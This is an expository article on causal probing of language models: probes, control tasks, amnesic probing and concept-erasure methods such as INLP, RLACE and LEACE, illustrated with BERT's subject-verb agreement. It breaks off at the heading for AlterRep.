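# Causal probing of language models, and reading output constraints before generation starts

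## What probing and causal probing are

Causal probing is a method for finding out which information inside a language model affects the model's output. A researcher picks a property of a text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, changes how the model represents it partway through the computation, and compares the resulting output with the original. The method grew out of ordinary probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a property from a model's internal state. Ordinary probing can show that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

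### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position and mixes in information from other positions. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. The base version of BERT, the model on which researchers developed most of causal probing, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token sentence produces 120 hidden states.

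The prediction comes from the last of these layers. The model multiplies the final hidden state *h* at a given position by a matrix *W* and adds a constant vector *b*. The result, *Wh + b*, contains one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a researcher comparing two candidate tokens can ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

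BERT is a masked model, trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Left-to-right models, such as those in the Llama family, compute each hidden state only from the tokens up to that position. They produce a distribution over the next token, select a token from it, append it to the text and repeat. Much of the evidence on how well causal probing works comes from masked models, but questions about planning ahead apply to left-to-right models, because only they generate text one token at a time.

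### The boy with the keys

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door" as its standard case. The blank stands for the special token that BERT receives in place of the hidden word. BERT passes if it gives "locks" a higher probability than "lock".

Two properties of this sentence matter: the number of the subject and the number of the noun closest to the blank. Each can be singular or plural. The subject, "boy", is singular, and in English grammar its number alone decides the form of the verb. The closest noun, "keys", is plural, which should make no difference. Linguists call a noun like "keys" an agreement attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would do well on many ordinary sentences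 but fail on this one.

This example is useful because the right answer is known in advance. If a method reports that the grammatical number of "keys" determines the verb's form, either the model has learned a bad shortcut or the method is faulty, and there are ways to tell which. For most properties of interest, there is no known answer to check a method against.

### What an ordinary probe can show

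*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the general definition of probing. A trained model maps an input *x* to an output *y*, computing a representation of *x* at layer *l* along the way. A probe is a separate classifier, trained with the model's weights frozen, that maps this representation to a property *z*. The simplest probe is linear. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability, for example that the subject is singular. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and its output depends only on how far the state lies along that direction.

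In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found that linear probes on BERT remove nearly all uncertainty about the grammatical number of a visible noun or verb at every layer. When the verb is masked, the mask itself has no number, so probes find no information about the verb's number at first. That information builds up over roughly the first seven layers as BERT incorporates the rest of the sentence.

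A probe's accuracy measures a correlation between BERT's hidden states and the labels, without using BERT's own predictions. Belinkov points out that the model and the probe are separate systems, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that BERT uses the information the probe reads.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that this problem occurs in practice. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every subject was singular, so subject number could not help with the task. Probes still predicted subject number from the encoders' representations with 76 to 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When the encoders were trained on the same amount of ordinary data, with singular and plural subjects mixed, probe accuracy was 77 to 82%. This was partly because the encoders started from pretrained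 word vectors, which already contain a good deal of information about number. Accuracy fell when the researchers started from random vectors instead. The encoders were small recurrent and bag-of-words networks, not transformers, but with transformers too, a probe can succeed on information that the task gave the model no reason to use.

Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number from BERT's representation of the subject noun, one layer at a time, and checked whether BERT still chose the right verb form. Erasing it hurt performance up to layer 8 but not in later layers, even though probes could read the noun's number almost perfectly in all 12 layers. By the last few layers, the information has evidently moved to other positions, and BERT no longer uses what remains at the noun, at least for this task.

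A model can only use information that is present, but a probe's success in reading that information does not show that the model uses it. A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form, so its failure does not show that the information is absent.

### Causal probing step by step

To get from presence to use, the researcher has to interfere with the computation. In the running example the procedure goes like this:

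1. Run the model on "The boy with the keys ___ the door" and record the original output distribution. At some layer *l*, take the hidden state at the blank. A probe trained on many other sentences reads "singular" from it.
2. Change that hidden state so that it encodes "plural" for the subject, while leaving everything else in it alone as far as possible. The input sentence stays the same.
3. Put the altered state back and let the model resume its forward pass from layer *l* + 1.
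4. Compare the two output distributions, in particular the probabilities of "locks" and "lock".

If probability moves from "locks" to "lock", that is evidence that the later layers use the encoding the researcher changed to determine the verb's form. As a check, the researcher can repeat the experiment on the number of "keys", which should not change the verb's form.

Changing the input to "The boys with the keys" would also change the verb, but it would change the computation everywhere, so the researcher could not tell which internal encoding caused the verb to change. Causal probing avoids this problem by changing one encoding at one place.

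The notation comes from the study of causality. Canby and colleagues write do(*Z* = *z'*) for an intervention that makes the hidden state encode a new value *z'* of the property *Z*, and do(*Z* = 0) for one that removes the property altogether. Researchers measure the difference between P(· | *x*), the model's distribution for input *x*, and P(· | *x*, do(*Z* = *z'*)). The notation describes the intended effect of the intervention. Researchers cannot directly set "subject number" to plural in a vector of 768 numbers, so they replace the whole vector with another one and hope that the two differ only in that property.

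### Why this is not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense

Papers on causal probing often call do(*Z* = *z'*) a counterfactual intervention. This conflicts with the terminology of Judea Pearl, whose work on causality is the source of the do-notation. Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Association concerns what occurs together in observed data, and ordinary probes work at this level. Intervention concerns what happens when someone changes a variable. A counterfactual concerns how a particular past event would have gone if one thing had been different, given what did happen.

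For language models, the distinction depends on randomness. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) makes it precise by splitting the choice of a token into a fixed part and a random part. The model adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and outputs the token with the highest total. This yields exactly the softmax probabilities. A true counterfactual keeps the random numbers of the original run and changes only the logits.

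The same intervention can have different counterfactual outcomes in different runs, because the output also depends on the random numbers added to the logits. Suppose "locks" has logit 2 and "lock" has logit 0, and an intervention changes these to 0 and 1.5. In one run, the random numbers are 0.3 for "locks" and 0.5 for "lock". The totals are 2.3 and 0.5, so the model outputs "locks". With the same random numbers after the intervention, the totals would have been 0.3 and 2.0, and the model would have output "lock". In another run, the random numbers are 2.0 and 0.1. The model outputs "locks" and would also have done so after the intervention, with totals of 2.0 and 1.6.

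Causal probing normally compares whole distributions without holding any random draw fixed, so it does not address this question. For this reason, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* that such experiments are more accurately called interventional queries. Little is lost, because whether a model uses subject number is a question about its distribution over verbs, which the second level can answer. Answering a third-level question also requires an extra assumption about how the sampling works, because two mechanisms can produce the same result under every intervention but different counterfactual results.

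### Amnesic probing

An early experiment of this kind used a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and updates an internal state as it goes. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to read grammatical number from that state. They then used the probes to correct the state just after the network had processed the subject. This considerably raised the network's accuracy on sentences with difficult subject-verb agreement, which showed that the network used the information the probes read.

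In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property to predict words by deleting that property from its hidden states. If BERT uses the property, its predictions should get worse. They trained a linear classifier for the property, deleted the directions the classifier relied on from the hidden states, and repeated this until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited states to the layer that predicts the word. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions, since any damage to a hidden state may make predictions worse.

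The experiment tested six properties at BERT's final layer. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly because the word itself was visible in the input. All numbers in the table are percentages.

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after deletion | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role in the sentence | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
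| Part of speech, fine-grained | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows show the main finding. Probes read phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet deleting them did not hurt performance. Coarse part of speech is also easy to read, but deleting it lowered performance by 32 points. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation across the six properties between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion. Six data points are too few to establish much about a correlation either way, so the phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence than the lack of correlation.

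Deleting information about phrase boundaries at the final layer tests only whether the last step, from hidden state to word, depends on that information. When the researchers hid the word and deleted the information at earlier layers, phrase boundaries did matter somewhat in the middle of the network. The final-layer result therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores phrase boundaries altogether, and any claim that a model uses a property needs to specify the layer.

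The upper rows have a different weakness. The procedure removed 738 directions from a vector of 768 numbers to delete grammatical role, and the random control shows that removing that many nearly destroys the model whichever directions are chosen. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. With the original deletion method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for grammatical role and for fine-grained part of speech. They then tried two gentler methods, which needed to remove only 41 directions for grammatical role. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 79% with one method and to 87% with the other, while removing 41 random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT does seem to use grammatical role,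 but the effect is much smaller than the original drop to 7% suggested.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test on phrase boundaries. The criticism that the method deletes too much probably doesn't undermine that result, because deleting too much should exaggerate a property's importance, and the measured importance was zero. The result is still open to the opposite objection, that the method deletes only what a linear classifier can read and may have left usable information behind.

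### Two questions

Both objections arise because an intervention may not have done what it was meant to do. If the output changes, the cause may be collateral damage to some other property. If the output doesn't change, the intervention may have failed to shift the target property, or later layers may have rebuilt it. Later layers can rebuild a property. After Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers still read it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Researchers therefore first need a way to check the intervention itself. Canby and colleagues propose measuring how fully the target property changed and how little the others did.

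The second question concerns text that the model has not yet written. In the sentence about the boy, everything that determines the verb is already in the text. But when someone asks a left-to-right model for a rhyming couplet, a fifty-word answer or a table, the rhyme word, length or layout belongs to an output the model has not started. Its hidden states may already encode these properties before the first token, or the model may determine them as it generates. Even if a probe can read the coming rhyme from those states, it takes an intervention to test whether the model uses that information when it writes the line.

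## Choosing a property and training the probes

A causal probing experiment can go wrong before anyone changes a hidden state. Most interventions use a probe to locate the property they are meant to change, so if the probe detects something else, the intervention changes that instead.

### The target and the property to hold fixed

Lasri and colleagues set two conditions for choosing a property and a task: the model can solve the task only by using the property, and it already solves the task well. Subject-verb agreement comes close to meeting the first condition. BERT meets the second, since it prefers the right verb form in 98.6% of the test sentences of Canby and colleagues. If a model did badly on the task, the researcher would learn very little from an intervention that had no effect, because the model might not represent the property at all. Checking for this problem takes very little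 effort, since the researcher only has to measure the unaltered model's accuracy.

The experiment also needs at least one property that the intervention should leave unchanged. In the running example, this is the number of the noun closest to the blank, which a probe can easily confuse with the subject's number. With a less closely related property, such as whether the sentence mentions a date, even a clumsy intervention might look precise. Choosing the noun's number limits the usable data because about 83% of the Wikipedia sentences that Canby and colleagues used have no such noun before the blank. Only the rest are useful for testing whether an intervention changes that noun's number. Whichever property is chosen, the experiment can't detect damage to properties that nobody labelled.

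### Position and layer

For each layer, Canby and colleagues train separate probes on the hidden state at the blank, where BERT predicts the verb.

A probe trained at one position may find an encoding that the model doesn't use at another. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT relies on separate sets of directions for the grammatical number of nouns and of verbs. Number information moves from the subject to the verb's position between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other tokens. Yet a probe trained on nouns and verbs together reads number almost perfectly, so its accuracy doesn't show that there are two encodings. Testing a noun probe on hidden states from verb positions would reveal the difference.

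### How much a probe can memorise

A probe can learn things that the language model did not. For most English words, the part of speech rarely changes from one sentence to another. A probe that can recognise the word from its hidden state could therefore learn a list of words and their parts of speech, even if the model represented nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "boy" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to encode these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They then trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, using hidden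 states from ELMo, a recurrent language model older than BERT. The figures are percentages, and the last column is the difference between the results for real and random tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
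| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The six probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. The large multilayer probes are also right more than 92% of the time on random tags, so their success on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on real tags and makes memorising much harder. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such probes, did not help. It shrank the gap between real-tag and random-tag accuracy from 4.2 to 3.4 points for probes with two hidden layers.

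Hewitt and Liang call this gap selectivity. Canby and colleagues use the same word for how little an intervention changes other properties, so "control gap" is less ambiguous. A small control gap does not show that the model lacks the property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probe may have relied on either the property or something irrelevant.

Ranking layers by the gap instead of by accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes predict part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%). On random tags, accuracy drops from 71.2% on the first layer to 65.2% on the second, so the second layer has the larger gap. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get part of their accuracy from recognising the word, which is easier there. Accuracy alone might suggest that training taught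 the second layer almost nothing about parts of speech, since even an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors gives 96.3%.

This result also points to a weakness of control tasks. The probe was the same in both layers, so its accuracy on random tags must depend on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into the same difficulty with a probe that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The probe reached 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. A different test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The gap between accuracy on real and random tags is therefore best for comparing probes on the same hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone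 who has the hidden states, including the bits needed for the probe. Memorising the labels increases this count, so the researcher can detect it without tuning the probe's size.

A control task is only useful if it contains the shortcut that the probe might take, which need not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning is. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the real probes beat the second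 control by 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must use information other than position.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) instead shuffles labels between whole sequences. On a task that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even, its control probes stay within 0.2 points of 50%, while the real probes are almost perfect. This control is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's because it gives the probe no rule to memorise and apply to new sequences.

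### Linear or multilayer

The control gaps favour linear probes. Linear probes also supply a direction, unlike multilayer probes, and many intervention methods work by deleting or shifting directions. Multilayer probes can also combine features in misleading ways. Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. They suspect that it combined two separate clues, the plural ending and the status as a name. Their linear probe made this mistake much less often.

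The argument for multilayer probes is that linear ones miss whatever the model stores nonlinearly. Hewitt and Liang found signs of such storage when they trained probes to identify which other word each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe scored 89.0% and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%. But the probe with a hidden layer also scored 93.0% on the random version of the task, so its advantage could have come from memorising. After they tuned both kinds of probe to memorise less, one with two hidden layers scored 92.8% and the simplest kind scored 91.0%. This is better evidence that some of the syntax is stored nonlinearly, although the tuned probe with two hidden layers still scored 89.8% on the random version.

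The right choice also depends on what the probe is for. A validation probe should detect any trace of the property that remains after an intervention, so extra capacity is useful. Canby and colleagues tried linear probes and probes with one to three hidden layers, and kept the one that was most accurate on held-out data, which was always a multilayer probe. They repeated their evaluation with linear validation probes to make sure that the ranking of interventions did not depend on this choice.

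### When two properties go together

A probe can read the wrong property without memorising anything. If plural subjects tend to occur with plural nearby nouns, a probe for the subject's number may partly read the nearby noun's number.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even where the target property alone allows perfect accuracy, so the second property cannot improve it. Their proof concerns linear probes trained to maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the closest training example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it runs long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate.

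Suppose, for example, that a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, and the second does the same for the nearby noun. When both nouns are plural, the state is (1, 1), and when only the subject is plural, it is (3, −1). When both are singular, it is (−1, −1), and when only the subject is singular, it is (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first number and a probe that adds the two numbers both classify all four states correctly, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of 2/√2, or about 1.41. Training therefore produces the second probe. An intervention that moves states along this probe's direction changes both numbers equally, so it alters the nearby noun's encoding as much as the subject's.

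Kumar and colleagues trained a model to detect contradictions between sentences, using only examples without negation words so that encoding negation would not help with the task. They then trained a probe for negation on the model's representations. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probe's data, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose with the correlation, although the representations still contained nothing about negation.

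### Removing the correlation

Suppose the subject and the nearby noun have the same number in 80 of 100 training sentences:

| | Nearby noun singular | Nearby noun plural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject singular | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Subject plural | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A probe that reads only the nearby noun gets the subject's number right in 80% of these sentences, so that accuracy is not good evidence on its own that the model encodes the subject's number. The problem shows up in the 20 sentences where the two nouns differ in number, all of which this probe gets wrong.

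Subsampling removes the correlation. The researcher keeps 10 randomly chosen sentences from each of the four cells and drops the other 60. Among the 40 that remain, the nearby noun is plural for half of the singular subjects and half of the plural ones. A probe that uses only the nearby noun now scores 50%, no better than chance.

The cells can differ in size, as long as the share of plural nearby nouns is the same for singular and plural subjects. In Canby and colleagues' test set, the nearby noun is plural in about 14% of sentences with a singular subject and 29% of those with a plural subject, based on their rounded counts. For their validation probes, they chose the largest subset of the training data in which the two properties are independent and the overall shares of singulars and plurals are unchanged.

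Subsampling discards data, works only for labelled properties, and doesn't guarantee that the probe will ignore the other property. It would not help in the two-number example above, because the margin there depends only on the closest states, not on how many sentences produce them. Kumar and colleagues found in their experiments that probes relied more on the other property as the correlation grew, so balancing the counts should help in practice. But a researcher should still check accuracy on the sentences where the properties disagree.

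Kumar and colleagues turn that check into a score. They train a second, clean probe on data in which the other property has only one value, for instance only sentences with a singular nearby noun. The score is |1 − *A*/*A\**|, where *A* is the accuracy of the probe under test on the disagreeing sentences and *A\** is the clean probe's accuracy on the same sentences. If *A* is 60% and *A\** is 90%, the score is 0.33. A score of zero means the probe under test does as well as the clean one where the shortcut fails.

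### Three sets of data

Canby and colleagues use 40% of their sentences to train the probes that guide interventions, 40% to train the validation probes and 20% for testing. If both kinds of probe were trained on the same sentences, they could share the same errors. For example, if both relied partly on the nearby noun, an intervention might change that noun's grammatical number, and the validation probe's output would wrongly indicate that the subject's number had changed.

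Canby and colleagues remove the correlation only from the validation probes' data. They train the intervention probes on the sentences as they occur, because researchers often cannot control for every correlation and the team wanted to measure how much harm leaving correlations in does.

A validation probe trained on separate data can still be inaccurate. In BERT's last layer, the paper's probe for the subject's number is 99.4% accurate, while always answering "singular" would be right about 70% of the time. The probe for the nearby noun's number is 88.4% accurate, compared with about 82% for always answering "singular". This second probe is only slightly better than a constant answer, so it is rather poor at detecting unintended damage.

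Splitting by sentence also leaves most words in both the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang's probes could succeed on random tags only because the test words had already occurred in training. Holding out words as well as sentences would prevent probes from succeeding this way.

### Separating what the model learned from what the probe learned

Random labels are an imperfect control, because they may be harder or easier to learn than the real ones. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, replace them with labels from an alternative set of rules that is exactly as hard as the real one. This requires data whose rules are fully known, so they trained a language model from scratch on a million small programs.

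Each program moves a robot around an 8-by-8 grid, using five actions: move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text gives the first grid, the last grid and the 6 to 10 actions that lead from one to the other, but never the grids in between. The trained model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new pairs of grids. Jin and Rinard wanted to know whether the model had also learned to represent the robot's position, its direction and whether it faces a rock after each action.

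The hidden states contain the first grid and the actions so far, so a strong probe could work out the robot's path by itself, even if the model had not. To measure this, Jin and Rinard invented a world in which the command to turn right makes the robot turn left, the command to turn left makes it move, and the command to move makes it turn right. They ran the same programs under these rules and trained a new probe, on the same hidden states, to predict the resulting positions. The two worlds are equally complicated, so a probe that works out the path by itself should do equally well in both. If it does better with the real rules, the model must have done some of the computation. The texts used for probing also had the first grid in place of the last one, because the real last grid would have revealed the real rules.

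Let acc(*A*, *B*) be a probe's accuracy when the language model was trained on rules *A* and the probe was trained and tested on rules *B*. Let *R* be the real rules and *S* the scrambled ones. The model's contribution is acc(*R*, *R*) − acc(*S*, *R*), which is how much accuracy would drop if the model had been trained on the scrambled rules instead. Measuring this directly requires training a second language model. Because the two sets of rules are symmetric, acc(*R*, *S*) is at least as large as acc(*S*, *R*). The difference acc(*R*, *R*) − acc(*R*, *S*), which requires only a second probe, can therefore be smaller than the model's contribution but not larger.

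Jin and Rinard applied this to hidden grids after 6 to 10 actions, which correspond to final grids that the model saw in training, and to hidden grids after 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions, which do not. The table gives approximate accuracies in percent at the end of training. The last column gives the accuracy after subtracting the accuracy under the scrambled rules.

| Grids | Hidden layers in probe | Accuracy, real rules | Model's contribution |
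|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 actions | 1 | 48 | 12 |
| After 6 to 10 actions | 2 | 51 | 15 |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions | 1 | 52 | 4 |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions | 2 | 58 | 7 |

The model's contribution was positive in every case, including for linear probes and for probes trained on one group of grids and tested on the other. But most of the accuracy remained when the rules were scrambled. Raw accuracy also ranked the two groups in the wrong order, since it was higher for the grids to which the model contributed less. Linear probes gave the lowest values on both measures, so the simplest probe was not the best at detecting what the model had learned.

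The outcome depends on the choice of alternative rules. When Jin and Rinard exchanged only left and right turns, the difference was noise around zero. They attribute this to the labels being too similar, since the robot usually ends up in a mirror image of its real position. In their view, one positive result is enough to accept the hypothesis, and a zero result for one alternative doesn't count against it. This reasoning is sound for exact expected accuracies, but with noisy measurements, a researcher who tries many alternatives may find a positive result by chance.

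The method is hard to apply to ordinary language, because researchers must define a world with different rules and have some idea of the text it would produce. Jin and Rinard give the example of a world where "dog" is an adverb, and nobody knows what text from that world would look like. Despite its name, the method also does not change the hidden states, so it cannot show whether the model uses its information about the robot's path when it writes a program.

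## Changing a property inside the model

A trained probe identifies which differences between hidden states correlate with a property. To intervene, the researcher also needs a rule that computes a new hidden state from the old one. Some rules delete the information the probe uses, and others set it to the opposite value. Other methods use no probe and derive the change from the model's hidden states on other inputs.

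### An example with two numbers

Suppose the hidden state at the blank in "The boys with the keys ___ the door" is just two numbers, *h* = (3, 1). One probe tests whether the subject, "boys", is singular or plural. It uses the direction *w* = (1, 0), and its score is the dot product *w*·*h* = 1×3 + 0×1 = 3. A second probe tests the same thing for the nearest noun, "keys". It uses the direction (1, 1)/√2, and its score is (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83. Positive scores mean plural and negative scores mean singular. The goal is to change *h* so that the subject's score becomes negative and the nearest noun's score stays positive.

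The part of *h* along *w* is (*w*·*h*)*w* = (3, 0). Removal subtracts this part once, and a full flip subtracts it twice. A scaled flip replaces it with a smaller part pointing the other way.

| Intervention | New state | Subject's score | Noun's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 3 | 2.83 |
| Removal | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Full flip | (−3, 1) | −3 | −1.41 |
| Flip scaled by 0.1 | (−0.3, 1) | −0.3 | 0.49 |

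The full flip makes the noun singular as well as the subject, because the two directions are only 45 degrees apart. Scaling the flip by 0.1 reverses only the subject. Any factor below 1/3 would do the same, since the noun's score stays positive as long as the first entry is above −1. But scaling by 0.1 leaves the subject's score at only −0.3, and later layers may not respond to that as they would to −3. Removal also affects the noun, reducing its score by three quarters.

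### Repeated deletion: INLP

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the deletion method behind amnesic probing. Each round trains a linear classifier on labelled hidden states, scales its weights *w* to length 1 and replaces every state *h* with *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*. The new states lie in the classifier's nullspace, the set of states for which *w*·*h* is zero, so the next round has to find another direction.

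For a property with two values, each round deletes one direction. Every new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the researcher can combine the rounds into a single matrix and apply it to any state.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each reveal part of the property. But INLP can also take more rounds than necessary, because the direction that best predicts a property is not always the best one to delete. In the earlier example of a misleading probe, plural subjects gave the states (1, 1) and (3, −1), and singular subjects gave (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The probe with the largest margin reads the direction (1, 1)/√2. Deleting that direction leaves (0, 0) and (2, −2) for plural subjects and (0, 0) and (−2, 2) for singular ones. Two of these states still reveal the number, so INLP also deletes (1, −1)/√2, which reduces every state to (0, 0). Deleting only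 (1, 0) would have left both groups with the same two states, (0, 1) and (0, −1).

INLP also leaves behind information that nonlinear classifiers can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of it on word vectors to remove the difference between words associated with men and with women. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they could still use the remaining information during causal probing.

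### A game between predictor and projection: RLACE

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that INLP can delete more directions than necessary. Their alternative, RLACE, looks for the best directions to delete instead of the best ones for prediction. The researcher fixes the number of directions *k* in advance, and the method then solves

min over *θ*, max over *P*, of Σ loss(*z*ᵢ, *θ*·*Ph*ᵢ)

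Here *P* is a matrix that deletes *k* directions, *θ* is a linear predictor that receives only what remains, and *z*ᵢ is the label of state *h*ᵢ. The optimization adjusts *θ* to lower the loss and *P* to raise it. A good *P* leaves even the best predictor with a high loss.

When the predictor is an ordinary linear regression and the label is a single number, a formula gives the solution with *k* = 1. The direction to delete is the covariance between the states and the labels. For the four states, this is (1, 0), which INLP missed.

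Classification has no such formula, so Ravfogel and colleagues alternate between a gradient step for the predictor and one for the projection. The set of exact projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. They therefore search a larger set that includes all such averages, the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. They recommend the smallest *k* that makes the predictor fail, to limit the damage to the rest of the state.

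### Removal in one step: LEACE

Deleting the direction between the two class averages takes even less work. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) calls this Mean Projection and compares it with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. The single projection hid the property from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

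*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant answer exactly when all classes have the same average state, so making the averages equal is enough to prevent linear prediction of the class. One direction has a short proof. For any convex loss, such as the usual cross-entropy, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average state. If all classes share that average, always giving the predictor's output for the average state does at least as well as the predictor itself.

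Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the states least in mean squared distance, among all edits that multiply the state by a matrix and add a constant. For a property with two values, the general formula reduces to

*h'* = *h* − [*a*·(*h* − *μ*) / *a*·*d*] *d*, with *a* = Σ⁻¹*d*

where *μ* is the average of all states, *d* is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. The state moves along *d*, but the distance it moves depends on *a*, the direction that a linear regression would use to predict the property. The researcher needs only labelled states, and there is no training loop and no strength to set.

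For the four states, *d* is (4, 0) and *a* is (1, 1). The table compares LEACE with simply deleting (1, 0).

| Subject | Original state | After deleting (1, 0) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Plural | (3, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Singular | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Singular | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Both edits leave the two classes with identical states. The average squared change is 5 for the deletion and 4 for LEACE. A probe that reads the first entry would classify the first state as plural before the LEACE edit and singular after it. Over all four states, the probe's answers no longer follow the true grammatical number, so the information is gone. But later layers that read the same direction receive a misleading value instead of none.

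In practice, LEACE deletes much less of the state than INLP. When *LEACE* repeated the amnesic probing of part of speech on BERT with 18 tags, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 of the 768 directions, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than chance. LEACE deleted only 17 directions. INLP hurt word prediction most at layer 6, but LEACE hurt it most at layer 11. Because INLP had deleted nearly half of the state, its result at layer 6 probably reflects the method more than the role of part of speech.

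Because LEACE does so little damage, a researcher can apply it at every layer, which stops later layers from rebuilding the property in linear form. The researcher has to fit the edits in layer order, each to states that the earlier edits have already changed. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, removing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions had no visible effect. An older method that ignores correlations between the entries of the state raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods stop linear classifiers from detecting part of speech, so the older method's extra loss most likely comes from damage to other information in the state.

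The guarantee covers only linear predictors, and it holds only across the dataset as a whole. For example, number might be unreadable overall but still readable among the sentences with a plural noun before the blank. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes global erasure from erasure within each class of the task. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains a projection to match the full distributions of the erased property's classes, not just their averages. It applies a version of LEACE first because this training doesn't guarantee equal averages. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can remove every nonlinear trace without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose.

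### Flipping a property: AlterRep

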